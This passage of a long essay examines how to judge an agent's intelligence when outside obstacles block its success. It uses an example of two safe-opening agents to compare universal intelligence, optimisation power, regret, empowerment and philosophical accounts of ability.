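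An observer needs more safes to see the difference when some are jammed. When the bolts work, one safe is nearly always enough. With 90% of the safes jammed, A has a 35% chance of opening none of the first ten, and the observer needs 44 safes to bring the chance of A opening none below 1%. With 99% jammed, the observer needs 459.

This method fails when some agents are blocked more often than others. Suppose a third agent, C, makes a mistake with the clue and narrows the codes down to twenty instead of ten. With ten tries, C opens half of the sound safes. If the guard jams 60% of the safes he gives to A and none of those he gives to C, A averages 0.4 and C averages 0.5, so C scores higher despite its mistake. Testing the agents on more safes won't help, because it only makes the estimates of these biased averages more precise. The observer has to find out how the guard chooses which safes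 to jam.

The guard could create a similar bias without disliking A, by jamming the bolt whenever he sees someone study the clue. Universal intelligence includes computable environments of this kind. They lower A's total only slightly if they have little weight, but they could have a lot of weight in a building where guards really behave like this.

Averaging also fails when an observer has seen the agents in only one environment, such as A and B at a single jammed safe. The observer could work out how each agent would do elsewhere only by knowing its policy, and ten wrong codes are poor evidence of a policy.

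### Environments where no action matters

A jammed safe is useless for comparing A with B, so a test designer with limited time would rather leave it out. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the definition into a test that an examiner could give to a person, an ape or a machine. They estimated that the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the total weight. This is a problem because many of the simplest environments do nothing interesting. Some, for example, give the same observation and the same reward forever.

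Such environments add the same amount to every agent's score, so they can't change the ranking, but they can hide how large the differences are. Suppose 80% of the weight belongs to environments where every agent scores 0.5, and 20% belongs to sound safes. A scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and B scores 0.4002. A is still ahead, but its score is now about 1.5 times B's instead of 1,000 times. The jammed safes didn't have this effect because every agent scored 0 on them.

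Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore use only reward-sensitive environments, in which the agent's actions can still change its reward. Their formal definition fixes a number n and requires that, whatever the agent has done so far, there are two equally long sequences of at most n further actions that give different total rewards. A single jammed safe fails this test. A row of safes in which a working one always follows a jammed one can pass it with n = 11, since after ten wasted tries the eleventh action might open the next safe.

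Some ordinary games fail too. In draughts, a player can reach a position where every move loses against a good enough opponent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest scoring a loss in 45 moves higher than a loss in 25, so that the player still has a reason to play well and the examiner can still learn something from a lost game.

They considered a stricter rule that would allow only environments where an agent can always return to any earlier situation. They rejected it because mistakes in real life often can't be undone, and because agents that can always recover tend to become greedy and less reflective. Their own rule allows environments where an agent can make an irreversible mistake, as long as its later actions still make some difference to its reward.

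Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also want environments to be balanced, meaning that rewards run from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random gets 0 on average. In one of their examples, a robot has three buttons, each matched to one of three cells. One cell holds a white ball, one holds a black ball and one is empty. Pressing the button for the white ball earns 1, the button for the black ball earns −1, and the button for the empty cell earns 0. The environment uses only four arrangements of the balls, all equally likely. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there.

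A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 0.5. One that always presses the second, or always the third, averages −0.25. Random pressing averages 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that looks for the white ball every time averages 1.

Balance rules out environments where random behaviour tends to be punished or rewarded, but not those where the agent's actions don't affect its reward. An environment that always gives a reward of 0 is balanced, and only the requirement of reward sensitivity excludes it.

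Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe reward sensitivity as "simply a practical thing". Leaving out an environment that is hopeless from the start seems harmless, since every agent would get the same reward there. Excluding environments that *become* hopeless after a mistake has real drawbacks. It would rule out the questioner with the gun, the example Legg and Hutter used to explain their measure, because nothing a dead player does can change her reward. More importantly, it would rule out traps that a careful agent could have noticed. If a warning sign stands beside a cliff, only an agent that heeds it survives. Heeding the sign surely reflects a difference in intelligence, which a test without irreversible mistakes can measure only through milder penalties.

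The rule also depends on what the reward includes. Suppose each try at a safe subtracts 0.01 from the reward. At a jammed safe, an agent that uses all ten tries scores −0.1, while one that walks away scores 0. The agents' actions affect the score again, even though the safe still can't be opened. An examiner who counts only opened safes can't give credit for recognising a hopeless task, and may throw out the cases that would show this skill.

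### A test by sampling

Legg and Veness (2011) built a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs and used them as environments, which avoided having to calculate each environment's complexity. Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a given program, so short programs turn up more often and no further weighting is necessary. An agent's score, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sample.

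Their reference machine ran BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random values. In each round the program received the agent's recent actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They threw out programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round and programs missing either an input instruction or an output instruction.

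A program that never reads its input can't respond to the agent, so this last step removes some of the environments where no action matters. Others remain, because a program can read the agent's action and then ignore it. Legg and Veness also ran each program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed. If a program gives a reward of 50 whatever the agent does, the reversed version gives −50, and the two cancel out in every agent's score. Reversing the rewards also gives an agent that acts at random an average of 0, the baseline that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had suggested. But the rewards balance only across each pair of environments, so a single environment may still give mostly negative or mostly positive rewards.

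Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. The simplest acted at random. The next recorded the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, is an approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead.

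When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as the researchers expected, with the random agent scoring 0 and MC-AIXI scoring highest. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower. The others kept their order, but MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learned slowly. Giving it more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

These 2011 results show that averaging over a huge and mostly meaningless collection of environments can still rank agents sensibly, but only in the sense that the ranking agreed with what the researchers already believed. The agents were also simple learning programs, and their order depended partly on the length of the trials, which is the problem that Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward was supposed to avoid.

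### The choice of reference machine

Every weight in the formula depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long string. Any universal machine, meaning one that can run every possible program, can simulate any other by using a translation program, so changing machines changes the complexity of any string by no more than a fixed number of bits. But a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, which is enough to change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking could change.

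*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how serious the problem is, so Hutter helped expose the weakness in his own measure. The paper uses a version with discounting, in which every score lies between 0 and 1, and allows any weights that a universal machine could produce.

Their simplest construction targets AIXI, the agent with the highest score on the original machine. They take the first action that AIXI would choose and describe an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that starts with that action, and 1 forever to any agent that starts differently. They then choose a machine on which this environment has, say, 99.9% of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

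The same trick works on the safe-openers. Suppose one kind of safe locks for good if the first code fits the clue and opens at once if it doesn't. If this safe has 99.9% of the weight and an ordinary safe has 0.1%, A scores 0.001 because its first code always fits the clue. B scores about 0.998 because its first code contradicts the clue 99.9% of the time. The order has reversed, even though neither agent has changed and both kinds of safe still have some weight.

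Leike and Hutter also show that almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, can score close to the maximum. For any policy that a computer could follow, they describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. With enough weight on this environment, the policy's score comes as close to the maximum as they like.

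A third construction makes the measure useless instead of misleading. It assumes that only a fixed number of early rounds count, and its reference machine gives equal weight to every way of relabelling the agent's actions in those rounds. For each environment that rewards going left, an equally weighted one rewards going right, so every agent gets the same score.

Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective". They accept that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest universal machines by looking at how easily universal machines can imitate one another, but the calculation he needed had no solution.

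Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short translation programs. But this rule can still admit machines that force agents to follow an arbitrary policy. By Leike and Hutter's figures, such a machine may need only about 10 extra bits to run programs written for the standard machine, if the constant that controls how strictly it enforces the policy is 0.001. Translating the other way takes a longer program, but not much longer if the policy is simple. Someone also still has to choose the standard machine.

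Defenders of the measure can point out that Legg and Hutter had already recommended a simple reference machine, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness offer some evidence for a related claim about weaker agents. They got much the same results after changing the number of symbols their machine used from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and swapping the order in which it returned rewards and observations. But these are small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness called their work a single data point. They were responding to an earlier warning by Bill Hibbard about reference machines, and their work came four years before the stronger results.

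Hibbard suggested leaving out all environments below some minimum complexity, which would make the score depend less on the machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it is unclear where to set the minimum. Without simple environments, an examiner also couldn't tell weak agents apart, and complex environments take longer to give a reliable result.

Legg and Veness also mention letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. They think that a very powerful agent would then do well on any reference machine. Practising seems a good way to handle the environment that punishes AIXI's first action, because an agent that had already met this environment could choose a different first action in the test. But it works only if the examiner can reset the environment after a fatal mistake, which is rarely possible in real environments.

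A commenter in the online discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* blames the starting beliefs instead. The commenter argues that nobody's actual beliefs would favour one particular universe so strongly that they stopped an agent from exploring reasonably. The comment is about building an agent like AIXI, but the point also applies to judging one. Few people who wanted to know whether A is more intelligent than B would put 99.9% of the weight on safes that punish anyone who uses the clue. But they would reject those weights because they know something about safes, and the formula for universal intelligence doesn't include that knowledge.

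Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge had about as much weight as its chance of occurring. They didn't build one, because it would be far harder than using BF. A judge who used such a machine would give up some of the universality that Legg and Hutter wanted, since an agent's score would depend on the world it was likely to live in. In return, A's lead over B would depend much less on the choice of programming language and more on how often clues turn out to be true, which an investigator can check.

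## Comparing what an agent achieved with what was possible

A judge needs many safes to find out how often clues are true. With only one safe, the judge can still compare what the agent achieved with what would probably have happened anyway, or with the best any agent could have done. When a guard interferes with the safe, these two comparisons can lead to very different judgments of the same agent.

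### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the outcome an agent reached with all the outcomes that were possible. The judge ranks the outcomes by the agent's own preferences, counts those at least as good as the one it reached, and divides by the total. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share, so each extra bit means the share is half as large. If there are eight outcomes, reaching the second best gives a share of 2/8, which is 2 bits. Reaching the best gives 3 bits, and reaching the worst gives 0.

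Logarithms help because the shares can be extremely small. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The calculation assumes that the judge knows what the agent wants. A mind might have wanted exactly the random-looking string that thirty coin tosses produced, and then the string would be worth 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a judge should assume a mind with a goal only if this makes the whole description of events shorter, including the words that describe the goal.

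Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "optimization power" more loosely, for Legg and Hutter's general idea of achieving goals in many environments, whereas Yudkowsky's bits describe a single outcome. In a comment under his post, Yudkowsky said that he doesn't directly equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain.

A reader of the post asked how the calculation changes if the domain makes some desirable outcomes impossible. Suppose a hiker ranks eight campsites, a flood closes her two favourites, and she finds the best one still open. If the judge counts all eight sites, three are at least as good as hers, counting her own, and she gets 1.4 bits. If the judge counts only the six open sites, hers is the only one that good, and she gets 2.6 bits. Counting only the open sites seems fairer, since nobody could have done better. But if the flood closes seven sites, she gets 0 bits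 for finding the last one, however hard it was to find.

### What would have happened anyway

Counting outcomes doesn't work for the safe, because there are only two, open and shut. Opening it would be worth 1 bit, the same as calling a coin toss correctly. Yudkowsky allows the judge to weight outcomes instead of counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum post by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, weights each outcome by its default probability, which is its probability if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Optimisation power is then minus the logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved.

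Doing nothing is a poor default here. A locked safe never opens by itself, so the default probability of it opening would be 0, and any agent that opened it would score infinitely many bits. A more sensible default is entering ten different codes at random, as agent B does. This opens the safe with probability 1 in 1,000.

The default should also have as many tries as the agent. If the default were a single random code, an agent that opened the safe within ten tries would get 13.3 bits instead of 10, and the extra 3.3 would come from the lock allowing ten tries. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that his measure leaves out the number of trials.

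Some things improve without any help. For example, a canoe may drift downstream towards the place its passenger wants to reach. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* accounts for this by comparing what happened with the system's average result over a range of starting conditions. The canoeist gets credit only for arriving sooner or getting closer than a drifting canoe would.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks finding the right default is basically the whole problem. A taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, so getting one there counts for more bits. To set the default, the judge must already know how hard tacos are to find in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to show. The problem is mild for the safe, because anyone can calculate the odds of guessing a code. But two judges assessing a career or a war could easily choose different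 defaults and get very different scores.

### Bits at the safe

With a working bolt and ten tries, opening the safe scores −log₂(1/1,000), or about 10 bits. Leaving it shut scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst one. Agent A always gets 10 bits. B gets the same 10 bits on the rare occasions when a random code works, because the score depends only on the outcome.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel remove this luck by averaging over the outcomes an action could lead to. B's expected score is then 0.001 × 10, or 0.01 bits, and A's is still 10.

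Now suppose the guard allows only one try. A random code opens the safe 1 time in 10,000, so success is worth 13.3 bits. A has ten codes that fit the clue but can enter only one, so it succeeds one time in ten and its expected score is 1.33 bits. This is 87% lower than before, although A uses the clue exactly as well.

If the guard jams the bolt instead, the door stays shut under every policy, including the default. A and B both get 0 bits.

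Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested other cases where an agent's score in bits doesn't match its intelligence. One imagined a vastly intelligent AI on a disk, which would score 0 because it has plenty of sensors but no means of affecting anything outside. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent. In a third example, a machine's only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. It vaporises the coin, then searches the universe to make sure the coin is gone. The machine gets at most about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

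The coin example shows that no agent can get more bits in a situation than the best possible outcome is worth, which is 0 at the jammed safe. These cases are strong objections to using bits from one situation to measure intelligence, a use Yudkowsky had disclaimed, but much weaker objections to using bits to measure effect, since the AI on the disk changes nothing.

Ranking outcomes also discards information about how much better one is than another. Second place out of three should count for more if it is nearly as good as first. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to include this information. They measured each outcome's reward relative to that of the worst outcome, then calculated what share of the default's expected reward comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached.

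In the safe example, their formula strangely assigns 0 bits to opening the safe, because all the reward that random codes earn comes from opening it, so the share is 1. Suppose the judge then adds an explosion to the list of outcomes. The explosion has no chance of happening, but the gap between it and a shut door is a million times larger than the gap between a shut door and an open one. Opening the safe is now worth almost 10 bits, because a shut door is almost as good as an open one compared with an explosion, and random codes nearly always leave the door shut. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard this dependence on the worst outcome as a defect.

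They also examine a method by John Wentworth that converts rewards into probabilities, so that the difference between two actions in bits equals the difference in their expected rewards. Raising A's reward for opening the safe from 1 to 100 would therefore multiply its lead over B by 100. They found no measure that avoided both problems.

### Scoring the plan

A judge who knows the odds can score the agent's plan and ignore how it turned out. Yudkowsky suggests asking how improbably good a plan's expected result is compared with those of all the plans the agent could have chosen.

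With one try at the safe, there are 10,000 plans, one for each code. Each of the ten codes that fit the clue has a 1 in 10 chance of working, and the others have none. A's plan is therefore among the best 10 in 10,000, which makes it worth about 10 bits whether or not its code is right. When scored by outcome, A's expected score was only 1.33 bits. Scoring the plan avoids penalising A when it picks a wrong code that was as promising as the right one, which happens nine times in ten.

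With ten tries, a plan is a set of ten codes, and there are about 2.7 × 10³³ such sets. A's plan is the only one that contains all ten codes that fit the clue, so it is worth about 111 bits. About 99% of the time, B's plan contains none of those codes and is worth 0 bits.

The jump from 10 bits to 111 comes from the huge number of sets and has little to do with A, which reads the same clue in the same way. A judge could reduce this effect by generating plans with random programs, as Legg and Veness did with their environments. This method favours short programs, so a plan's score would roughly measure the length of the shortest program that produces a plan at least as good. If a short program can work through the clue, A's plan would score far fewer than 111 bits.

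None of this helps when the bolt is jammed, because every plan has an expected reward of 0. All plans are then equally good, so A and B score 0 bits again. The shortest program that does as well as A is one that does nothing.

### Recovering from disturbance

Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system in *The ground of optimization* (2020) includes obstruction. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from any of a much larger set of starting states, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Flint looks mainly at how much disturbance the system can absorb on the way, while Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is.

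One of his examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. A satellite, by contrast, has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a small push.

A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. If the valley also contains a robot that wants the ball at the bottom, a sufficiently intelligent robot will move the ball over the barrier. Flint counts this as stronger optimisation because the system copes with more kinds of disturbance. James drew a similar contrast between Romeo and the iron filings, but Flint applies it to the whole valley rather than the robot alone.

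Flint also describes a program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2), a correction that shrinks to 0 as x² approaches 2. Starting from 1, the estimate first moves to 1.004 and eventually settles at about 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, later corrections bring it back to about 1.414.

The program's basin is smaller than Flint claims, since it does not include every number the computer can represent. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, which is the wrong root. An estimate of 100 jumps to about −3,900 in a single step and then grows out of control. Both cases illustrate Flint's general point, which still holds, that every basin has a boundary and a system pushed past it stops heading for its target.

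A and a working safe together form an optimising system whose target is an open door. If somebody moves the keypad or shuffles A's list of codes, A still enters all ten and the door opens. B and the same safe don't form such a system, because the door usually stays shut even when nobody interferes. A jammed bolt puts A's system outside the range of conditions from which it can reach its target, so A's failure there doesn't rule out great robustness within that range. But the judge can't credit A with that robustness without knowing how A copes with disturbances while the bolt works.

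Because Flint's definition treats agent and environment as one system, it doesn't distinguish between a bent bolt and a blow to A's head. Both are disturbances that keep the door shut. Flint also describes a property, duality, that would help. In a highly dualistic system, an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. A robot may cope well when somebody shifts the vase it is carrying, yet stop working after a tiny change to its own memory. A tree has no such division, because no part of it grows the rest. A and the safe are easy to separate, so a judge can examine the bolt before blaming A.

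### Regret

Optimisation power measures how much better an agent does than a default. Regret instead measures how much less reward the agent's policy earns, on average, than the best available policy would have.

With ten tries at a working safe, the best policy given the clue always opens it and earns 1. A also earns 1, so its regret is 0. B earns 0.001, so its regret is 0.999. With one try, the best policy earns 0.1. A's regret is again 0, and B's is 0.0999. When the bolt is jammed, the best policy earns 0, and so do A and B, so both have a regret of 0.

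| | A's expected bits | B's expected bits | A's regret | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tries | 9.97 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.999 |
| One try | 1.33 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0999 |
| Jammed bolt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the agents to one try removes most of A's bits but leaves its regret at 0, because the limit also lowers the best possible result. Bits measure how much effect an agent had, so they fall when something obstructs it. Regret adjusts for the obstruction, but it adjusts too much when nothing can be done. B then gets a perfect 0 for entering random codes, as would an object that did nothing.

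An agent's regret depends on which policies count as "available". Someone who already knew the code would open the safe on the first try. Compared with that person, A has a regret of 0.9 in the one-try case, even though it made the best use of everything it knew. The driver stuck behind the overturned lorry would likewise have regret when compared with someone who knew about the accident in advance. Measuring regret against the best policy given the agent's evidence avoids blaming agents for lacking information they couldn't get.

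The comparison also depends on what an agent could have known about the bolt. The damage is hidden, so a jammed safe looks like any other. Suppose that one safe in ten has a jammed bolt. Averaged over all the safes that look the same, the best policy earns 0.9, A earns 0.9 and B earns 0.0009. B's regret is the difference between the best policy's average and its own, which is 0.8991. Its regret is the same even if the safe in front of it is jammed, because the calculation uses what B could have known beforehand.

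This version of regret does distinguish between the agents at a jammed safe, and it seems the better one for judging a choice, but the judge can no longer calculate it from results. B's regret is high because B ignored the clue, which the judge can't tell from the shut door.

### Room to act

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed another baseline measure, empowerment, in 2005. It ignores what the agent actually does and asks how much its actions *could* affect what it later observes:

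empowerment = max I(actions; later observations)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the later observations give about the earlier actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A person who can walk into any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, which falls to 2 bits if somebody locks four of the rooms.

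Uncertainty reduces empowerment. On firm ground, the choice between two squares would give the mouse 1 bit of empowerment. On ice where the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, the same choice gives it only about 0.19 bits, and on ice so slippery that the choice makes no difference, it gives 0.

Suppose the only observation we count at the safe is whether the door is open. When the bolt works, both agents have 1 bit of empowerment, because some sequences of codes open the door and others don't, even if the agent has no idea which ones do. When the bolt is jammed, both have 0. Reading the clue makes no difference, so A and B have the same empowerment in all three cases. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it sees, regardless of how intelligently it chooses them.

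That makes empowerment a poor measure of intelligence but a fairly good measure of obstruction. A drop from 1 bit to 0 means that the agent has lost control of what it sees happen to the door, and the judge can calculate this drop without knowing the agent's goal. But the agent may still be able to reach its goal. A blindfold would also reduce A's empowerment to 0 by this count, since A could no longer see the door, but A could still open the safe if it had already read the clue.

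### Whether efficiency counts

Two agents may get the same result while one uses far more time, memory or energy. Some definitions make efficiency part of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, quoted by Legg and Hutter, calls intelligence the ability "to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Wang's definition requires an agent to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and Yudkowsky ends his post by calling intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization".

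Legg and Hutter consider this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention it. If it isn't, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter still regard efficiency, the amount of intelligence an agent gets from each unit of computation, as an important goal for AI research, but they treat it as a separate property.

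The rat example is a convincing objection to dividing intelligence by brain size. Kurzweil's word "optimally" leads to a similar problem. Taken literally, it would rank a beetle that uses a tiny brain perfectly above a person who uses a large one carelessly.

The claim that resource limits are superfluous is less convincing. In the forum discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, a participant defends a version of it for Yudkowsky's measure, arguing that the score already reflects limits on time and memory because an AI that calculates forever without achieving anything, or has too little memory to finish, scores 0. This works when the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. But in Legg and Hutter's formal scheme, the environment waits for the agent to act on each turn. An agent that thinks for a second and one that thinks for a century get the same universal intelligence if they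 choose the same actions. Their formula does reward agents that learn from few observations, which Legg and Hutter call being "data efficient", but not agents that use less computation.

Bits alone don't show how much work a result took, either. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify. Success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one of these strings. In the second, the digits must form a sound file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although writing a good song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because a person sees the short program at once, without noticing the mental work this takes. A searcher that could only try strings at random would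 find the song sooner.

One way to include effort is to divide an agent's bits by the resources it used. Suppose B spends a minute entering its codes, and A needs an hour because it studies the clue first. A gets about 0.17 bits a minute and B gets 0.01. If the clue took A 1,000 minutes, the two agents would tie, although A would open every working safe and B would open one in a thousand. A tie may be right for somebody who pays the agents by the minute and has plenty of safes, but it seems wrong as a comparison of intelligence. This measure also can't distinguish between agents at a jammed safe, because 0 bits divided by any amount of time is 0.

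Resource limits fit more naturally into regret, where they help determine which policies were available. Suppose the clue is a cipher that nobody could break by hand in less than a year, and the guard gives A one afternoon. A fails to break the cipher and enters ten codes at random. Compared with a policy that uses the deciphered clue, A has a regret of 0.999. Compared with the best policy that anyone could have worked out by evening, its regret is 0. A judge can accept everything Legg and Hutter say about the rat and still prefer the second figure, because the guard's deadline prevented A from finding the code, just as a jammed bolt would have prevented it from reaching the contents of the safe.

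## Ability without opportunity

A deadline that stops agent A from breaking a cipher doesn't make A worse at breaking ciphers. Most people would also say that when the bolt is jammed, A is as capable as ever and the guard has only taken away its chance to succeed. On this view, a blocked agent keeps its intelligence but lacks an opportunity, meaning the outside conditions it needs to use its ability. Philosophers have long argued about what it means to have an ability that one can't currently use, often because they wanted to know whether people have free will, and their distinctions also help with the example of the safe.

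### General and specific ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two equally trained tennis players. One is standing at the service line with a racket and a ball, while the other has neither and is miles from a court. The first player has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs to do it. The second can't serve now, but she has the general ability to serve and has done so many times before.

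At a working safe, A has both the general ability to open safes by using clues and the specific ability to open that safe. Jamming the bolt removes only the specific ability. B never had the general ability, so the two agents still differ at the jammed safe, even though neither can open it.

B does open one working safe in a thousand, and in a weak sense it was able to open those. The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes simple abilities of this kind from intentional ones, which require some control over the result. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll one in the simple sense. The philosopher Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime, but we would not say that he can hit it.

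On an old definition with roots in David Hume's work, a person is able to do whatever she would do if she tried. This suits blocked agents because it doesn't require past success, but it counts some people as able who aren't. Keith Lehrer imagined having such a horror of small red sweets, perhaps because they looked like drops of blood, that he couldn't choose to take one. He would take one if he chose to, so a version of the definition based on choosing counts him as able to take one, even though he isn't.

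The definition also leaves out people who are able. In 1956 J. L. Austin gave the example of a short putt that he missed but could have holed. He did try, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. Austin meant that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not on a calmer day or a smoother green. His case differs from the jammed safe because nothing blocked the ball. Good golfers sometimes miss, just as A usually picks a wrong code when the guard allows only one try.

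A defender can reply that the definition covers only specific abilities, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability on that stroke but kept the general one. But general ability then needs its own definition, and it is the kind that matters most for judging a blocked agent.

Some philosophers look for that definition in the dispositions of objects. Something *masks* a disposition when it prevents the effect without removing the disposition, as boron rods do when they stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. The jammed bolt seems to mask A's ability. Randolph Clarke objects that a person with a masked capacity may well be unable to act, in an ordinary sense of "unable". If something beyond a person's control would stop every attempt, it isn't up to that person whether to use the capacity. Clarke is right about that sense, and it matters to somebody who needs the contents of the safe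 tonight. But an employer hiring a safe-opener wants to know what A can do with most bolts, even if this one is jammed.

### A success rate across possible situations

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) replaces the single "would" with a proportion. In the simple version of her account, an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to succeed. Austin can miss one putt and still have the ability, because he holes the ball in most such situations. The darts player misses in nearly all of his, so he lacks the ability.

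Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the agent's track record, the share of its actual attempts that succeeded. The track record is only evidence of the modal success rate. If A had tried only jammed safes, its track record would be 0%, even though its success rate across working safes would still be 100%. B would have a track record of 100% if it had tried just one safe and opened it by luck, but its success rate would be 0.1%.

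Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence also covers more than an agent's actual record, but it uses the same weighted set of environments for every question. In Jaster's account, the relevant situations depend on the question. When people ask about a general ability, they hold the agent's stable features fixed and let the rest vary. Most of these features are internal, but the ability to impress John also depends a good deal on what John is like. Some internal features vary too, so a high jumper with a broken leg still has her general ability to jump. When people ask about a specific ability, they also hold fixed many facts about the agent's present situation.

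If every fact is held fixed, the only situation to consider is the actual one. An agent is then able to do whatever it intended and did, and unable to do anything it tried and failed to do. Jaster accepts this as a legitimate but extreme sense of ability. In this sense, A and B are equally unable to open the jammed safe. A strict outcome-based definition of intelligence is based on roughly this sense.

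For Jaster, an opportunity depends on the external circumstances. The judge holds those fixed and asks whether the agent succeeds in enough of the situations where it intends to. Suppose B is at a working safe, and the judge lets B's habit of ignoring clues vary. B opens the safe when it reads the clue, so it has an opportunity, though it lacks the ability to use it. A, at a jammed safe, has the ability but lacks the opportunity.

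The contrast depends on what the judge treats as external, and Jaster concedes that the line is unclear. She asks whether a golfer has an opportunity to hole a putt when an unseen bump in the grass will divert the ball, and answers, "Maybe. Maybe not." She is equally unsure whether a broken leg removes an opportunity or only prevents someone from taking it.

### Skill, condition and situation

The broken leg is easier to classify with three categories instead of two. The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes a performer's inner skill, her present condition and her situation. A good driver keeps her skill while she is asleep, but she is in no condition to drive. When she is awake and sober on a road covered with oil, only her situation prevents her from driving well.

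These categories distinguish a blow to A's head from a bent bolt, which Flint's definition couldn't do. The blow harms A's condition and the bolt worsens its situation, but neither necessarily affects its skill. If intelligence is a skill, a failure counts against A's intelligence only if it comes from a lack of skill.

Conditions can last, however. A man who has slept four hours a night for thirty years reasons worse than he would after a long rest, and it is hard to say whether he is an intelligent man in poor condition or a less intelligent one. Jaster's emphasis on stable features suggests that the longer a condition lasts, the more it counts as part of the agent. This rule seems sensible for most purposes, but it would be harsh on someone with an undiagnosed, treatable illness.

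In Sosa's best-known example, an archer aims well but a gust blows the arrow off course. The shot was skilful, although it missed. If a second gust blows the arrow back onto the target, the shot is both skilful and accurate, but the archer doesn't get full credit because the hit was due to the wind. Sosa calls a shot "apt" only if it is accurate because of the archer's skill.

The two gusts show that a judge who corrects for bad luck should also correct for good luck. Suppose the guard jams the bolt, regrets it, and opens the safe himself while A is entering its codes. A used the clue well but didn't open the safe.

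### Aristotle's doctor

Aristotle judged skill separately from success. In the *Topics* (book I, chapter 3), he says that a doctor won't heal every patient and an orator won't persuade every audience, but that they have an adequate grasp of their craft if they use every available means. By this standard, we can judge a doctor's skill from the treatment, before we know whether the patient recovers.

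This standard distinguishes between the safe-openers. A left nothing out, since it read the clue and entered every code that fitted, while B had the same clue and didn't use it. The bolt doesn't affect either judgement.

The standard needs care when no means are available. If a disease has no treatment, even a quack who sits by the bed and does nothing has omitted none of the available means. B got a perfect regret of 0 at the jammed safe for the same reason. As with regret, a judge can avoid this problem by counting the means that seemed available at the time, which at the safe included reading the clue.

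A judge of this kind must know medicine, or at least what other doctors would have tried. Doctors learned which treatments work partly by seeing who recovered. Aristotle's standard therefore still relies on results, but it uses those of many past cases to judge conduct in a new one, which protects a good doctor from blame for one incurable patient.

### Stephen Hawking and the fair test

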